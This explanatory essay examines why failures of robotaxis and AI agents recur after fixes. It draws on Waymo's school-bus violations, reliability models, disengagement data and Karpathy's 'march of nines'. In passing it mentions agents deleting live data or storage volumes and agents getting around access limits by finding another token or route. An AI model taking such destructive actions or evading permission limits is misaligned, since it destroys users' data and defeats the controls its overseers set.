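A failure can persist after a fix even when it is common and easy to describe. In 2025, schools in Atlanta and Austin reported that Waymo's cars were passing school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, an Austin school district official said the cars treated a bus like a stop sign.

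Waymo told the district that software updates were in place by November 5. By November 20, the district had counted five more violations. It then lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests. After the tests, the official reported another two or three violations. Waymo recalled the software in December, but the Austin total had reached 24 by mid-January.

One of the January violations had a different immediate cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports federal investigators' preliminary finding that the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. From the street, this looked like the same failure as before, but improving the car's recognition of buses would not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer.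 Because several causes can lead to the same violation, fixing one may not prevent the violation from happening again.

In November 2026, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo said it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, though that period includes the summer holidays.

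This should have been one of the easier failures to fix. The law states what a driver must do, the situation recurs every school day, and Waymo could borrow the buses. Austin also had cameras on all 519 of its buses, so violations were likely to be noticed.

### Noticing and reproducing an agent's failures

Agents have no equivalent of the bus cameras. In the model, engineers learn of every failure, but an agent's users may miss some failures and not report others.

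Unreported failures have the same effect as slow repairs. If the developer hears about only one failure in 20, each type of failure occurs 20 times on average before anyone can start fixing it. Both the upper limit and the long-run failure rate become 20 times higher.

A developer who receives a report then has to reproduce the failure. Bishop and Bloomfield assume that diagnosis is easy but warn that it often isn't in systems that respond to events in real time. Agent failures are in some ways easier to reproduce than car crashes, because a harness can save the text the model received and run the same step again. But the websites and databases the agent used may have changed, and the model may produce a different output from the same text.

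If an agent issues a harmful command in 1% of runs from a particular starting point, an engineer who repeats the run 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing the command. After changing something, the engineer would need about 300 runs without the command to be reasonably confident that the rate had fallen below 1%. This is practical for a short task in a test environment, but much less so for one that takes several hours and uses paid services.

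Some fixes for agents also have side effects, like the error note that made Llama models keep trying after an error they couldn't recover from. A developer who tested only the original failure would have missed this.

### Replaced models and changing tasks

Robotaxi companies change their software too, but agent developers may replace the whole model several times in a couple of years. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about a system may no longer be valid once its model, instructions or tools change. They recommend recording each change and retesting whatever it affects.

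Suppose an agent has 1,000 failure types at each release, and each new model undoes all the fixes made to the previous one. If users run 10 million tasks between releases, the upper limit on the failure rate at the end of each model's life is one in about 27,000 tasks. Another ten years of fixing would not lower this limit, because the count of tasks starts again from zero with each release.

Most developers can save past failures as tests and run them on each new model before release. These tests will catch a failure that returns in the same form, but they are less likely to catch a new model that handles the saved case correctly and fails on a slightly different one.

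A change of tasks causes a similar problem even if the model stays the same. Bishop and Bloomfield describe software that people use in several different ways, one after another. Each new way of using it exposes faults that earlier use could not have revealed, so failures rise before they fall again. Once people have gone through all the uses, the original limit applies.

One set of their data, from telephone switching equipment, seems to show this. Some of the shortest times between failures came after extensive use, apparently because new installations had different configurations or patterns of use. Customers are likely to want only a limited number of switch configurations, but users of a general-purpose agent may keep finding new ways to use it indefinitely.

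### Fixes to instructions, training and access

Pan and colleagues count retraining, revised policies and tighter permission checks as repairs to an AI system. Some can remove more types of failure than others. The table shows how each might apply after a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

| Fix | Example | What it removes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Tell the agent never to delete a storage volume | Some of the failures that the wording covers | The model doesn't always follow the text |
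| Model training | Train the model on cases where the right response is to stop and ask | Possibly many similar failures, but only testing can show which | The next model may behave differently |
| Harness or access rights | Give the agent a token that can't delete volumes | Every failure that requires this deletion through that token | The agent finds another token or another route |

Instructions are the quickest to change, because a new sentence can take effect on the next run. But a sentence written after an incident tends to address only that incident. An agent told never to delete a storage volume might still empty the database stored on it.

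Training can help with more than the failure that prompted it, since a model that has learned to stop after one kind of mismatched login may also stop after another. It is the only one of these fixes that could improve the agent's response to situations nobody has thought of. The developer has to measure the improvement on cases not included in the training.

A limit on access can remove a whole class of failures with certainty, provided it covers every route to the action. Suppose system B is an agent whose failures are counted per task instead of per mile, and 4,000 of its 10,000 failure types end with the deletion of live data. Fixing the first ten failures one at a time reduces the rate from 10 per million tasks to 9.99, while one effective limit on deletion reduces it to 6. The limit also covers failure types that have not yet appeared, so it lowers the long-run rate even if the number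 of types is unlimited.

The remaining 6,000 types still need other fixes. Some of them occur when the agent does something it must be able to do, such as editing a file, but does it incorrectly. Limiting access has another advantage when the harm is permanent, because fixing failures after incidents means each type must cause damage at least once before anyone removes it. That may be acceptable for a broken web page, but not for the loss of the only copy of a hospital's records.

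### Reasons to expect faster progress with agents

Agents can accumulate experience much faster than cars. Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke, quoted in strangecosmos's *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, said the company's fleet experiences every week or month what a driver might experience once in a lifetime. If a popular agent's users ran 10 million tasks a day, a type of failure that occurs once per 100 million tasks would appear about every ten days.

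Developers also don't have to wait for these failures to harm a user. They can copy a software environment, plant an error in it and run an agent there many times, as the Cornell team did. Simulated driving is also useful, but a simulator has to imitate the physical world, whereas a test database can be a real database with invented customers. The main limitation is that a person or program has to come up with the situation to test.

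Once a fix exists, the developer of a hosted agent can deliver it to every user at once. Robotaxi companies can also update their whole fleets, so agents have a smaller advantage over robotaxis than over human workers, who each have to learn from a colleague's mistake.

Fixing failures may also come to require less human work. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If such systems work as well in everyday development, a shortage of engineers would no longer limit how many failures get fixed.

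The result still applies only to failures that somebody had already identified. In the model, it concerns the effort needed to remove a type of failure, and doesn't measure how many types remain unseen or how quickly new ones arrive. A fix may also only make a failure rarer. If it removes nine-tenths of a type's occurrences, the remaining tenth will be harder to find.

### Karpathy's "march of nines"

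Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, expects slower progress. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he described the improvement of self-driving cars as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% reliability adds the second, and 99.9% adds the third. In his experience, each nine takes the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there.

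Karpathy thinks the same applies to software that people depend on, where a mistake could expose millions of people's personal data. He thinks software engineering is harder than driving in some ways because it has "more surface area". Driving is only one of the thousands of things people do.

His claim about equal work fits one version of the failure-type model well. This version assumes there are as many failure types with rates between one per million tasks and one per 10 million as between one per 10 million and one per 100 million, and the same number in each rarer tenfold range. Bishop and Bloomfield show that the failure rate is then *k*/*T*, where the constant *k* reflects the number of types. Each tenfold improvement, or extra nine, requires about 2.3*k* fixes, which is 23 if *k* is 10.

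Each nine also requires ten times as much exposure as the one before. Agents have their clearest advantage here, since tasks are cheaper to run than cars. Karpathy accepts that software is far easier to change than anything physical and expects faster adaptation there. But an agent's greater surface area probably means a larger *k*, and so more fixes for each nine. Automated repair could help with those fixes, if it works on failures nobody selected in advance.

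Patel objected that self-driving teams spent years giving their cars basic abilities that language models have from the start, such as making sense of a slightly unfamiliar scene. Bringing an agent into a new line of work might therefore resemble bringing a finished robotaxi to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced because he thought language models still had many gaps. Models have improved a great deal since that interview, but the Princeton finding that reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy suggests that Karpathy was at least partly right.

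Karpathy's claim that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb based on his own experience rather than measurements. Agents might need less work per nine if one round of training removes many types of failure, or more if new tasks keep adding them.

### Measuring whether the fixes are working

Developers could find out which is happening by tracking failures per unit of exposure over time. Pan and colleagues did this for self-driving tests run in California between December 2017 and November 2019. They analysed 479 disengagements (occasions when a car leaves its automated mode) from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox.

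They found that disengagements became less frequent at Cruise and Pony AI, after allowing for miles driven and the tendency of events to cluster. Waymo's rate showed no clear change, and Zoox's was flat. Total counts without mileage would have ranked the companies differently. A company that records exposure, in this case miles driven, can therefore track whether disengagements are becoming less frequent. These trends don't show which cars were safest, because a disengagement is not a crash.

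For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest using hours of work or tool calls in place of miles, and recording the model version, tools and permissions with each failure.

With such records, a developer could track the number of new failure types per million tasks. If that number fell steadily while reporting and the mix of tasks stayed roughly the same, it would suggest that the fixes are reducing the failures that remain. If it stays flat after hundreds of fixes, the agent either has very many rare failures or is acquiring new ones as fast as the developer removes them. In both cases, the developer would do better to restrict what the agent can do than to keep fixing one failure at a time.
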